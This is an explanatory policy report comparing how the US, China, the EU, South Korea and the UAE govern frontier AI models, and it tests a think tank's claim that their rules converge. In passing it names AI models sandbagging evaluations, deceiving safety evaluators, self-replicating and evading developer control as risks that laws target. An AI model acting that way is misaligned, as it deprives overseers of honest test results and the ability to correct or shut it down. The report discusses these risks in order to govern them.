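# How the United States, China, the European Union, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates Govern Frontier AI: Where Their Rules Converge and Where They Differ

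## The claim that five governments are converging

Frontier AI governance consists of the laws, government programmes, technical standards and company policies that deal with the most capable general-purpose AI models. The United States, China, the European Union, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates all have such measures. Some bind developers by law, some ask for their cooperation, and some come from companies or laboratories rather than governments. The claim that these measures are nonetheless converging comes from *The Essential Convergence*, a 90-page report that the Mumbai think tank Strategic Foresight Group launched in Geneva in July 2026.

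### Frontier models and why governments single them out

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write software, answer questions about chemistry, draft contracts and, with the right tools, carry out long tasks on a computer by itself. There is no fixed list of frontier models, because the frontier moves every few months and each law defines such models differently.

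Developers train a model by having a computer adjust billions of numbers, called model weights, until the model reproduces the patterns in a very large body of text and other data. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model or retrain it to remove its refusals. Some developers keep the weights on guarded servers and sell access to the model. Others publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight. Nobody can recall weights once they have been published or stolen.

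Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single calculation on decimal numbers. The figure 10^26 FLOP recurs in the convergence debate. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed of a leading AI chip in the mid-2020s, would need about 116 days of continuous running to do that much arithmetic. Compute appeals to regulators because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. But it is only an indirect measure of ability, and a given amount of compute can produce a more capable model as algorithms improve. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, estimates that algorithms become about three times more efficient each year.

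Pre-release testing means checking a model for dangerous abilities before the public can use it. The tester may be the developer, a government body or an outside evaluator. The tester typically gives the model tools and sets it tasks that stand in for a harmful project, such as breaking into a copy of a real network or correcting a faulty laboratory procedure. The model's score is then compared with that of human experts or with a level fixed in advance. A high score should lead the developer to add safeguards or hold the model back. A low score is harder to interpret, because a more persistent tester might have got a higher score from the same model, and a model can underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

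Most AI law concerns particular uses, such as hiring or credit scoring. That approach suits frontier models poorly because the developer does not choose how they are used. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI governance challenges part 2* belongs to a series that divides the regulatory problems of advanced AI into unexpected capabilities, safety in deployment and proliferation. These categories explain much of what governments have tried. Testing addresses abilities that even the developer did not foresee, safeguards address misuse by customers, and controls on weights address copying. In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, Rescorla (2026) tells officials that existing models can already help attackers, including with sophisticated cyberattacks.

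### The Strategic Foresight Group and its report

Sundeep Waslekar, the report's principal author, founded the Strategic Foresight Group in 2002. The author's note to his *Revolution Inside AI* describes a long career in Track Two diplomacy, unofficial talks that run alongside those between governments. Strategic Foresight Group's *Existential Risks* (2026) states that, since January 2025, the group and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, have jointly steered "a process of developing convergence" among countries with substantial AI capabilities. Before that, the group spent three years running a dialogue of experts from the five permanent members of the UN Security Council with the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), a foundation that later co-hosted the report's launch. Because the group works to bring about convergence, it has some reason to find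 it. This does not make the finding wrong, but it is a good reason to check the laws themselves.

The report covers eight jurisdictions. *New Report Finds Emerging AI Safety Convergence Between the United States, China*, a press note from the ICT4Peace Foundation, which also co-hosted the launch, lists India, Brazil and South Africa alongside the five already mentioned. According to the note, the report shifts the debate from what governments should do to what they are already doing. It says they are converging on assessment of frontier models, evaluation and safety testing before deployment, protection of weights, and incident reporting.

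Waslekar and colleagues divide governance into a supply side and a demand side. Supply-side measures regulate those who build AI, through testing, disclosure, incident response and limits on certain uses. The group sees two weaknesses in them: they depend on a handful of states where developers work, and models reach other countries anyway through open weights and online access. Demand-side measures regulate AI where people deploy it, so a country that builds no frontier models can still set conditions for entry to its market, through certification, government purchasing rules or compulsory insurance. The distinction matters for the UAE in particular. The executive summary names China, the EU, Brazil, South Korea and the United States as jurisdictions that are trying out supply-side tools. It mentions the UAE later, as an investor in AI infrastructure with leverage on the demand side.

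The report names four categories of extreme risk, which the ICT4Peace Foundation set out in its account of the launch:

- Offensive cyber capabilities. Models could find software flaws and run attacks in many stages without human help. The category also takes in AI inside nuclear command and early-warning systems, where less time to decide could lead to a catastrophic mistake.
- Biological and chemical weapons. The group holds that non-experts with advanced models can already write laboratory protocols that approach expert quality.
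- Large-scale persuasion and manipulation, meaning coordinated influence campaigns that undermine elections and public trust.
- Irreversible loss of human control over highly autonomous systems. The warning signs listed are self-replication, acquiring resources independently, deceiving safety evaluators and self-improvement without supervision.

The group's list of four risks has changed over time. In January 2026, at the launch recorded in Strategic Foresight Group's *India's AI Gambit* (2026), Waslekar listed biological and chemical weapons, disruption of nuclear weapons, self-replication, and models going out of control. By July, the nuclear danger had been placed under cyber and self-replication under loss of control, and manipulation had been added. The July press note narrows the four to two "ultimate dangers", weapons of mass destruction and irreversible loss of control, and builds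 the report's main proposal around them. The number of governments that share the group's concerns therefore depends on which list is used, and manipulation is the item most likely to change the count.

Behind the proposals lies an argument about the burden of proof. Most safety regulation learns from accidents, as aviation does. Waslekar and colleagues think that some AI failures would leave no second chance, and they compare the position to that of the physicists who, before the first atomic test in 1945, had to ask whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. According to Founding Fuel's *Why AI Needs a New Safety Architecture* (2026), which quotes the report at length, the group does not try to estimate the probability of catastrophe. It asks whether anyone can show with confidence that "dangerous dynamics decay faster than they propagate". The idea resembles the reproduction number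 of an epidemic: if each failure sets off fewer than one further failure on average, the chain dies out. Under this test a developer has to demonstrate safety, and uncertainty counts against release. (Founding Fuel, an Indian online publication, has co-hosted an event with the group, so its account is a friendly one.)

### What the group proposes

The main proposal is a Global Compact on Extreme AI Risks, which would keep national systems and add minimum safeguards. It has five parts. An international accord would define unacceptable systems, including those that enable weapons of mass destruction. A protocol would set common standards for identifying and managing frontier risks. An incident exchange would collect safety failures, near misses and the findings of red teams, who attack a system to expose its weaknesses. An insurance facility would use pricing to encourage safety, since insurers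 would want evidence of safety before covering a dangerous system. Releasing the most dangerous scientific models would require "two-key" approval from both the developer and an independent overseer.

Waslekar made a more modest claim at the launch, saying that countries "can agree on the compute level of 10^26-27" as the threshold for high-risk models, and on a register of dangerous incidents. According to the ICT4Peace Foundation's report of the remarks, Waslekar also said that all countries prefer evaluation before deployment and need to explore common standards for it.

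Only the remark about evaluation describes what governments want now. The compute band and the register are things they could agree on. The report and the material around it also mix description with proposal. The press note says that governments are "increasingly adopting complementary approaches". The report presents "essential convergence" as the solution, a framework that states have yet to build. According to Founding Fuel, the report concludes that AI safety governance is becoming more multipolar and is not settling on a single regulatory model. These positions are compatible if governments converge only on a few safeguards against a few dangers and remain free to differ on everything else, which is a narrower convergence than the headline suggests.

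### The article that popularised the claim

*The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026) appeared in Forbes three days before the launch, and the GCSP reposted it with a disclaimer that the views were the author's own. This article is the source of the five-capital grouping. It describes the pieces as "emerging independently across Washington, Beijing, Brussels, Seoul, and Abu Dhabi", and treats India, Brazil and South Africa as background.

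The Forbes writer reports the group's position that a compute range of roughly 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP could serve as an international anchor if governments revise it as algorithms improve and use it only against the four named risks. The article pairs this range with a second test, whether a model shows abilities well beyond the previous state of the art.

The 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents is best treated as the Forbes article's suggestion, not the Strategic Foresight Group's. The article notes that New York's RAISE Act, a state law on frontier models, sets a window of about 72 hours, and recommends a similar window generally because aviation, nuclear power and public health already work to such deadlines. Nothing in the passage credits the idea to the Strategic Foresight Group. Waslekar's reported remarks and the press note mention incident registers and reporting mechanisms but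 give no number of hours. The Free Press Journal, an Indian newspaper, later wrote that the group's report recommends mandatory reporting within about 72 hours, but its story follows the Forbes article closely, sometimes almost phrase by phrase, so it is weak evidence of what the report contains.

### Three meanings of convergence

People who disagree about convergence are often talking about different things. The word can refer to similar wording, similar legal duties or similar practice.

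Wording is similar when official documents name the same dangers and use the same terms. If a Chinese standards committee and an American legislator both write about loss of control, their wording has converged, even if neither text is binding. Wording is easy to copy, and governments can use the same phrase for different concerns.

Legal duties are similar when developers in different places must do the same things and face comparable consequences for refusing. A law that requires testing and a government programme that invites it can use the same terms and list the same dangers without imposing similar duties, because developers may decline to join the programme.

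Similar practice means that developers and officials act alike in which tests they run, who sees the results, and whether a bad result ever delays a release. Practice can converge without law, as when companies in two countries adopt the same evaluations because their researchers read the same papers. It can also diverge under identical laws if one regulator inspects and another does not.

Thomas Greminger, the GCSP's executive director, came close to this distinction in *Launch of the report on global compact on extreme AI risks* (Greminger, 2026). He described the responses so far as "national, reactive and disjointed", then said that shared perceptions of threat "can lead to a convergence of responses". He was making a claim about current wording and perception, and expressing a hope that duties and practice would follow.

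More pessimistic writers tend to focus on other issues. After the Paris AI summit of 2025, the German research institute GIGA described fundamental disagreements between the EU, with its rights-based rules, and the United States, which favoured deregulation. It also placed China and the UAE among the autocracies that combine state-led AI governance with military and surveillance uses. Chatham House (2026), the London policy institute, argued in March that rapid progress towards global governance may have to wait for a crisis, much as the Chernobyl disaster led to agreement on nuclear safety norms. By December, in *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026), the institute saw an opportunity in Britain's G20 presidency, provided that Washington and Beijing take part. None of this strictly contradicts the Strategic Foresight Group, because states can disagree about rights, markets and military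 power while fearing the same pathogen. But the absence of a binding agreement weakens any claim that governments are converging on more than which dangers they fear.

### Evidence of different kinds

The Forbes article gathers the evidence for convergence in its most compact form. The items come from quite different kinds of document.

| Jurisdiction | Item cited | Kind of document | Cited in support of |
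|---|---|---|---|
| United States | June 2026 executive order on advanced AI | Order setting up a voluntary scheme | Testing before release |
| United States | Great American AI Act | Discussion draft of a bill | Compute threshold |
| California and New York | SB 53 and the RAISE Act | State statutes | Incident reporting |
| China | TC260 framework | Guidance from a standards committee | Compute threshold, testing |
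| China | Shanghai AI Lab framework, written with Concordia AI | Research paper | Testing before release |
| European Union | AI Act | Statute | Duties for the most capable models |
| South Korea | AI Framework Act and decree | Statute | Compute threshold |
| United Arab Emirates | G42 framework | One company's policy | Testing, escalation of incidents |

The article's verbs obscure these differences. It uses "requires" to describe the testing provisions in a framework by the Shanghai AI Lab, a research institute, and the consultancy Concordia AI. A laboratory can set requirements for itself, but it cannot impose them on other Chinese developers. The evidence for the UAE is the policy of G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, and the strongest American evidence on incidents comes from two states, not the federal government. The article relies on a statute that covers the whole jurisdiction only for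 the EU and South Korea.

Each item therefore needs to be checked separately for what its text provides, whom it binds and what has happened under it. The two main statements of the case differ even on basic facts. The Strategic Foresight Group's executive summary describes Brazil and South Korea as still "developing legislative approaches", while the Forbes article counts both among the countries that "have passed laws".

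## The main measures in each jurisdiction and their legal force

As of early December 2026, the European Union, South Korea and California impose binding safety duties specifically on developers of frontier models. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. China's binding rules cover generative AI services for the public and do not single out frontier models. The US federal government runs a voluntary scheme, and the UAE has no binding rule for frontier developers.

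| Jurisdiction | Measure and issuer | Date | Whom it binds | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Executive Order 14409, president | 2 June 2026 | Federal agencies; developers may join | Order creating a voluntary scheme |
| United States | Order against state AI laws, president | December 2025 | Federal agencies | Order |
| United States | Great American AI Act, six House members | 4 June 2026 | Nobody | Discussion draft |
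| United States | FRONTIER Act, the same six | 23 July 2026, revised 19 November | Nobody yet | Bill in committee |
| United States | SAFE AI Act | 2026 | Nobody | Outline |
| California | SB 53, state legislature | In effect since 1 January 2026 | Frontier developers | Statute |
| New York | RAISE Act as amended, state legislature | In effect from 1 January 2027 | Frontier developers active in the state | Statute |
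| European Union | AI Act, chapter on general-purpose models, Parliament and Council | Duties from 2 August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026 | Providers that place models on the EU market | Statute |
| European Union | Code of Practice, independent experts working for the Commission | July 2025 | Companies that sign | Voluntary route to compliance |
| China | Interim Measures on generative AI, internet regulator and six other bodies | In effect since 15 August 2023 | Providers of services to the public | Binding ministerial rules |
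| China | AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, TC260 | September 2026 | Nobody | Guidance |
| China | Frontier AI risk framework, Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI | July 2025 | Nobody outside the lab | Research framework |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act and decree, National Assembly and government | In effect since 22 January 2026 | AI businesses serving the Korean market | Statute and decree |
| United Arab Emirates | Frontier safety framework, G42 | February 2025 | G42 | Company policy |
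| United Arab Emirates | Decree-law on AI in federal entities, federal government | December 2026 | Federal bodies | Law on the state's own AI |

### Federal orders in the United States

An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. It can direct how agencies use powers and money that Congress has already given them, but it cannot by itself impose licensing requirements or fines on private companies. President Trump's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), imposes neither. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers can show the government their most cyber-capable models before wider release.

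One clause bars officials from treating this part of the order as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", so a developer that declines to take part breaks no rule. Another denies outsiders any right to enforce the order in court, so a member of the public who thinks the government has tested too little cannot use it to sue.

The order's mandatory provisions are directed at officials. CISA had 30 days to issue directives on defending civilian federal systems, and the Treasury had the same time to set up a software vulnerability clearinghouse, which companies can choose to join. The attorney general must prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, under existing criminal statutes. None of these provisions regulates how a company builds or releases a model.

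The administration considered going further. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine frontier AI frameworks by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, traces the change in attitude to April 2026, after Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which had reportedly found thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, spoke of a possible order under which models would reach the public only "after they've been proven safe". But the order issued in June was voluntary, as are the separate testing agreements that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has with five developers.

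Ten days after the order, the government used export controls to bar non-US citizens from Mythos and a second Anthropic model, Fable. The federal government can therefore bind a frontier developer where an older statute gives it the power. No federal statute sets general safety duties, and the states have been filling that gap.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is the only American frontier-safety statute to have been in force throughout 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). In 2024, Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, and commissioned an expert report on what a law should contain. SB 53 adopted key parts of that report.

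The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires every "frontier developer", a term defined by training compute, to publish information about new models and report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. "Large" frontier developers, which are defined by revenue as well as compute, must also publish a safety framework. The attorney general can seek civil penalties.

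California requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. The leading companies already had such documents as company policy, but they could rewrite or ignore them without legal risk. Because of this wording, a large developer now breaks the law if it departs from its own framework, although it still writes most of the content itself.

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, with a memorandum objecting that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She had already agreed changes with the legislature. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026 and that they bring the act into line with California's.

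S. 8828, the bill amending New York's RAISE Act, repeals the original article and replaces it with a new one, according to the text published by the New York State Senate. The bill also moves the effective date from 90 days after signature to 1 January 2027. Accounts of the act from before March 2026 may therefore describe provisions that no longer exist. When the Forbes article cited the act in July 2026, the act's duties were still nearly six months from taking effect.

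The new article defines a frontier model, a catastrophic risk and a critical safety incident in almost exactly California's words. This is convergence of legal duties as well as wording, but between two states in one country. The differences lie mainly in administration:

- New York gives the job to an office inside its Department of Financial Services, which can write regulations and may consider further reporting requirements. The duties could therefore grow without a new vote in the legislature.
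- Large developers must file a disclosure statement with that office, renew it every two years and pay a share of the office's costs. Without a current statement they may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state.
- The act applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, and it exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities.
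- The deadline for reporting an incident is much shorter than California's.

The filing requirement only slightly resembles a licence. The statement covers ownership, addresses and contacts, and nothing in the act lets the office refuse a filing because it considers a model dangerous.

Illinois approved a frontier AI bill, SB 315, in 2026. According to CSIS, the bill requires outside evaluation, which California and New York both considered and dropped. Bills in Michigan and Massachusetts have not advanced as far. CSIS concludes that the most demanding state proposals have failed, while those close to what companies already do have become law.

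### The dispute over preemption

Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law. Under the US Constitution a valid federal statute overrides state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can also close a whole subject to the states, with or without federal rules to replace theirs. A president cannot do this by order. (States can do the same to local government: SB 53 itself overrides city and county rules on catastrophic risk from frontier developers adopted since the start of 2025.)

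In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to attach a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to a large budget bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. The administration then used its existing powers to issue the December 2025 order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. The order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states whose laws the administration considers onerous. In March 2026, the White House sent Congress recommendations for a light national framework that would override current and future state laws.

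The order leaves every state statute in force unless a court or Congress acts. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) reports that the Justice Department intervened in a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado over its law on algorithmic discrimination. A ruling against Colorado would not necessarily threaten SB 53, which mostly requires disclosure.

Political pressure may have done more than litigation to hold back state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that a frontier AI bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, died in the state Senate after the administration sent a letter opposing it. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the letter mattered. Fiefia later unseated a sitting state senator. The pressure failed in New York, where Hochul signed the amendments three months after the December order, and in Illinois,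 which acted later still.

### The bills in Congress

The most developed attempt at a federal statute is the Great American AI Act. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released it with four colleagues on 4 June 2026 as a discussion draft, which sponsors circulate for comment before introducing a bill. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the 269-page draft would have required large developers to publish safety frameworks, and its definition of catastrophic risk was close to California's.

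The preemption clause in *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (2026), from Representative Jay Obernolte's office, covered state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model and would have expired after three years. States could still have regulated how people use or deploy AI. According to a document from Trahan's office, the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", and state attorneys general would keep the power to enforce the federal standards. The draft also used the heading "Federalization" for this part, but Roll Call found that the text did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

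The two sides disagree over whether the federal duties should be a minimum or a maximum. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the draft turned a floor for state legislation "into a federal ceiling". If a new danger appeared, a state could not add a rule about model development until the clause expired or Congress acted. The sponsors reply that developers of the most powerful models need one set of duties, and that this kind of oversight works better at federal level. Which position is stronger depends largely on how quickly Congress would update the law, and its record on technology legislation supports Carson's.

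On 23 July the same six members, three from each party, introduced a narrower bill. Obernolte's office said in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) that it had developed the bill as part of the June framework and that the requirements would increase with the developer's size. They include risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports. The bill would also allow emergency federal orders against a model in cases of imminent catastrophic risk. A separate bill from the same day would give the Department of Homeland Security its own power to order shutdowns, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

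The July text also changed the preemption clause. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, says that preemption matches "the governance functions the Act occupies". States could not impose new substantive obligations on developers concerning catastrophic risk from frontier AI, but other laws on AI development, such as California's rule on disclosing training data, would presumably survive. This change won over some of the June draft's critics. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that promotes independent audits of AI, praised the "narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions", according to Capitol Releases, a site that collects congressional press statements.

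Narrower preemption would still displace the state laws that matter most here. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, notes that the sponsors' summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 among the laws the bill would displace. It objects that Congress would be replacing working laws with a federal version that might not survive review. It also notes that the bill dropped the June draft's protection for whistleblowers. SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against employees who report catastrophic dangers, but California would lose that protection too if it counts as an obligation that the federal act displaces.

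The House referred the bill, H.R. 9925, to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space and Technology Committee. *US HB9925* (2026), a page on the legislative tracker LegiScan, still listed it as pending before Energy and Commerce in September. A revised text followed on 19 November. The SAFE AI Act exists only as an outline. None of these proposals is legally binding. When the Forbes article cited the June draft's compute threshold, California's was the only American statute that applied such a threshold to developers.

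### What Democratic control of Congress changes

Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 midterm elections and take control in January. Bills that have not become law by then lapse, so the FRONTIER Act's sponsors will have to reintroduce it unless it passes in the last weeks of the session.

Democratic committee chairs will then decide which bills receive hearings and votes. A ban on state AI laws with no federal duties attached, like the one that failed in 2025, has little chance under them. A compromise that pairs strong federal duties with some preemption remains possible, since three Democrats sponsored the FRONTIER Act. Four of the Act's six sponsors sit on the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026).

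President Trump can veto any bill Congress passes, and an override takes two-thirds of each chamber. Most bills also need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate. The executive orders stay in force until a president revokes them, a court blocks them or a statute overrides them, but Congress can restrict the money agencies spend on carrying them out. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, written with Lisa Klaassen and Kate Klonick, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the midterms, but thinks the new Congress could produce a federal standard and tougher oversight. The survival of state laws does seem more likely than a federal standard, because state laws continue if Congress does nothing, whereas a federal standard requires Democrats, some Republican senators and the president to agree on what the states must give up.

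### The European Union

The EU's AI Act is a regulation, so it applies in all 27 member states without national legislation. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and most of it concerns uses of AI, such as hiring and medical devices. Its fifth chapter places basic duties on nearly all providers of general-purpose models and further safety duties on providers whose models pose "systemic risk", the Act's term for the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. A provider is whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. An American or Chinese company therefore falls under the chapter if it offers a general-purpose model in the EU.

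The chapter's duties began on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then, its AI Office has been able to demand information, evaluate models and seek changes, and the Commission has been able to impose fines. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. At the end of 2026, the EU has the broadest binding regime of the five, but its enforcement powers are less than five months old.

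The Act states the safety duties in general terms, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice explains how a company can meet them. Independent experts drafted the code after consulting developers, researchers and civil society groups, and the Commission published it in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter concerns only models with systemic risk.

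Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but the Act's obligations apply to them either way. A signatory can point to the code to show that it complies with the Act. A company that refuses to sign must show compliance by other means, and can expect more questions from the AI Office. The American testing framework differs because an American developer that declines to join has no underlying duty to meet.

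Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were among the first to sign the code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, included no major Chinese developers.

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, delayed the duties for high-risk uses of AI from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products to August 2028. It left the safety duties for general-purpose models in place, and the Commission's enforcement powers over them began on the original date. For frontier AI, the EU has become stricter in practice since the summer, even though the Omnibus is sometimes taken as a sign that Europe is retreating from AI regulation.

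### China

China has no general AI statute. Its main binding instrument for frontier AI is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, issued with six other government bodies in July 2023. The Measures took effect on 15 August 2023. They are ministerial rules, which rank below laws passed by the National People's Congress but still bind companies.

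China's generative AI measures apply to anyone who offers such services to the public in mainland China. Services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the regulator. Many of the provisions concern illegal information, personal data and the quality of training data. The measures exclude organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the Chinese public, so a laboratory could train a very capable model and use it internally without being covered. California's law, by contrast, requires large developers to assess catastrophic risk from internal use and send summaries of those assessments to the state.

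Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content. An article on AI in the amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, calls for better risk monitoring and safety supervision but sets no specific duties for frontier developers.

The AI Safety Governance Framework, which the literature on convergence cites most often, comes from TC260, China's national technical committee for cybersecurity standards. The committee published the first version in September 2024, the second in September 2025 and version 3.0 in September 2026. The framework is guidance, so developers are not legally required to follow it.

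TC260's documents can still gain force over time. In 2024 the committee published a technical document on basic security requirements for generative AI services. The regulator soon used it in practice as the benchmark for security assessments, and it later became a recommended national standard. Companies that needed approval therefore had good reason to follow it, even though it was formally optional. The frontier parts of the governance framework could gain force in the same way, but only if a regulator built them into an approval process.

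The Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025. It does not bind other developers, but because the lab is state-backed, the framework is useful evidence of what well-connected Chinese researchers consider good practice.

China's binding AI rules mainly cover services and content, and its agreement with other governments on frontier dangers rests on guidance. This could change if the new legislation that Beijing announced in late 2026 is enacted. The State Council, China's cabinet, included an AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but left it out in 2025.

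### South Korea

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act (also called the AI Framework Act in English-language sources) in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. The act supports the AI industry and sets duties for transparency, "high-impact" uses such as health care and lending, and the safety of very large models.

The act leaves important details, including the compute threshold for the safety duties, to a presidential decree, which the government issues without a further vote in the Assembly. The threshold is therefore binding but fairly easy to revise, which is useful because algorithmic progress keeps making it out of date.

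The act applies to foreign companies when their conduct affects the Korean market or Korean users, and larger ones must appoint a representative in the country. It exempts AI used solely for national defence or security. The Ministry of Science and ICT, which administers the act, has promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines. Developers therefore already have legal duties in South Korea, much as they did in the EU before August 2026, but are unlikely to be penalised soon.

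### The United Arab Emirates

Law in the UAE comes from the federation, the seven emirates, and financial free zones that have their own commercial law and courts. None of them has a published rule that places safety duties on developers because of what their general-purpose models can do.

G42's framework is usually cited as evidence of how the UAE governs frontier AI. G42 and other companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, promising to publish plans for managing severe risks, and G42 released its framework in February 2025. G42 wrote the framework and can change it, and no UAE law requires the company to follow it. OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks also began as voluntary documents, but California's SB 53 now requires those companies to follow theirs. G42's framework does not bind the Technology Innovation Institute, the state-funded Abu Dhabi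 laboratory behind the Falcon models, which signed the Seoul commitments separately.

The federal decree-law of December 2026 is as binding as a statute, but it concerns AI in federal government entities. It could still affect private developers through their contracts with ministries, which would make it an example of what the Strategic Foresight Group calls demand-side governance.

The discussion paper from Abu Dhabi Global Market, one of the UAE's financial free zones, is part of a consultation and is not binding. The Dubai International Financial Centre, another free zone, has had a binding regulation on autonomous systems since 2023, but the regulation covers only the processing of personal data. The national government published an unenforceable charter of AI principles in 2024. The UAE may well share the other four governments' concerns about frontier AI, but it has not yet imposed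 legal duties on developers to address them.

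## The dangers each set of rules covers

The Strategic Foresight Group's four extreme risks closely match the list in the EU's Code of Practice but only partly match the other texts. Cyberattack appears in more of the texts than any other risk. The American frontier statutes omit manipulation of the public, and South Korea's safety duties name no specific danger.

| Text | Cyberattack | Chemical and biological weapons | Manipulation of the public | Loss of control |
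|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | If the model acts without meaningful human oversight | Yes | No | If it could cause mass harm |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | As in California | As in California | No | As in California |
| United States, June 2026 order | Yes, its main concern | Outside its focus | Outside its focus | Outside its focus |
| European Union, Code of Practice | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
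| China, TC260 framework | Yes | Named in version 1.0 | Named in version 1.0, as "cognitive warfare" | Yes |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act, safety duties | Not named | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| United Arab Emirates, G42 framework | Yes | Biological only | No threshold | No threshold |

### "Catastrophic risk" in California and New York

SB 53 combines a scale of harm with a list of causes. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its use or deployment of one, will materially contribute to a disaster of a stated size. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done at least one of the following:

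- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

CSIS summarises the harm thresholds in current American bills as "more than 50–100 deaths and more than $1 billion in damages". Under California's SB 53, either measure is enough, and serious injuries count towards the 50. New York's original 2025 text set the threshold at 100 people dead or injured, but the March 2026 amendments adopted California's figure along with the rest of its definition.

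The definition is narrower than the list of causes suggests. If a criminal gang used a model to write malware and then directed the attack itself, the definition probably wouldn't cover the attack, because people would be overseeing it. It may also exclude some attacks that hostile states automate with frontier models, which the Forbes article reposted by the GCSP puts first among its dangers. A model's evasion of control counts as a catastrophic risk only if it could foreseeably lead to 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

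The single-incident rule excludes harm that builds up gradually. If a model carried out 20,000 unconnected frauds of $100,000 each, the losses would total $2 billion, but the developer could argue that no single incident came near the threshold. SB 53 also excludes risks from information that anyone could find in much the same form outside a foundation model. A developer can therefore discount a model's textbook knowledge of pathogens and concentrate on help that a library or search engine would not provide.

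All the American state bills in CSIS's comparison cover mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks and serious crimes committed with little human control. Most also cover loss of control.

### "Systemic risk" in the European Union

The AI Act sets three conditions for a systemic risk and includes no casualty figure. The risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the model's reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products and services that other companies build on the model.

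The Code of Practice makes this more concrete. An appendix to its safety and security chapter specifies four systemic risks that every signatory to the chapter must assess:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, meaning that a model enables attacks or accidents, for instance by making weapons easier for malicious people to develop.
- Loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The code lists self-replication, self-improvement, deception and power-seeking among the possible sources.
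- Cyber offence, meaning that a model enables large and sophisticated attacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
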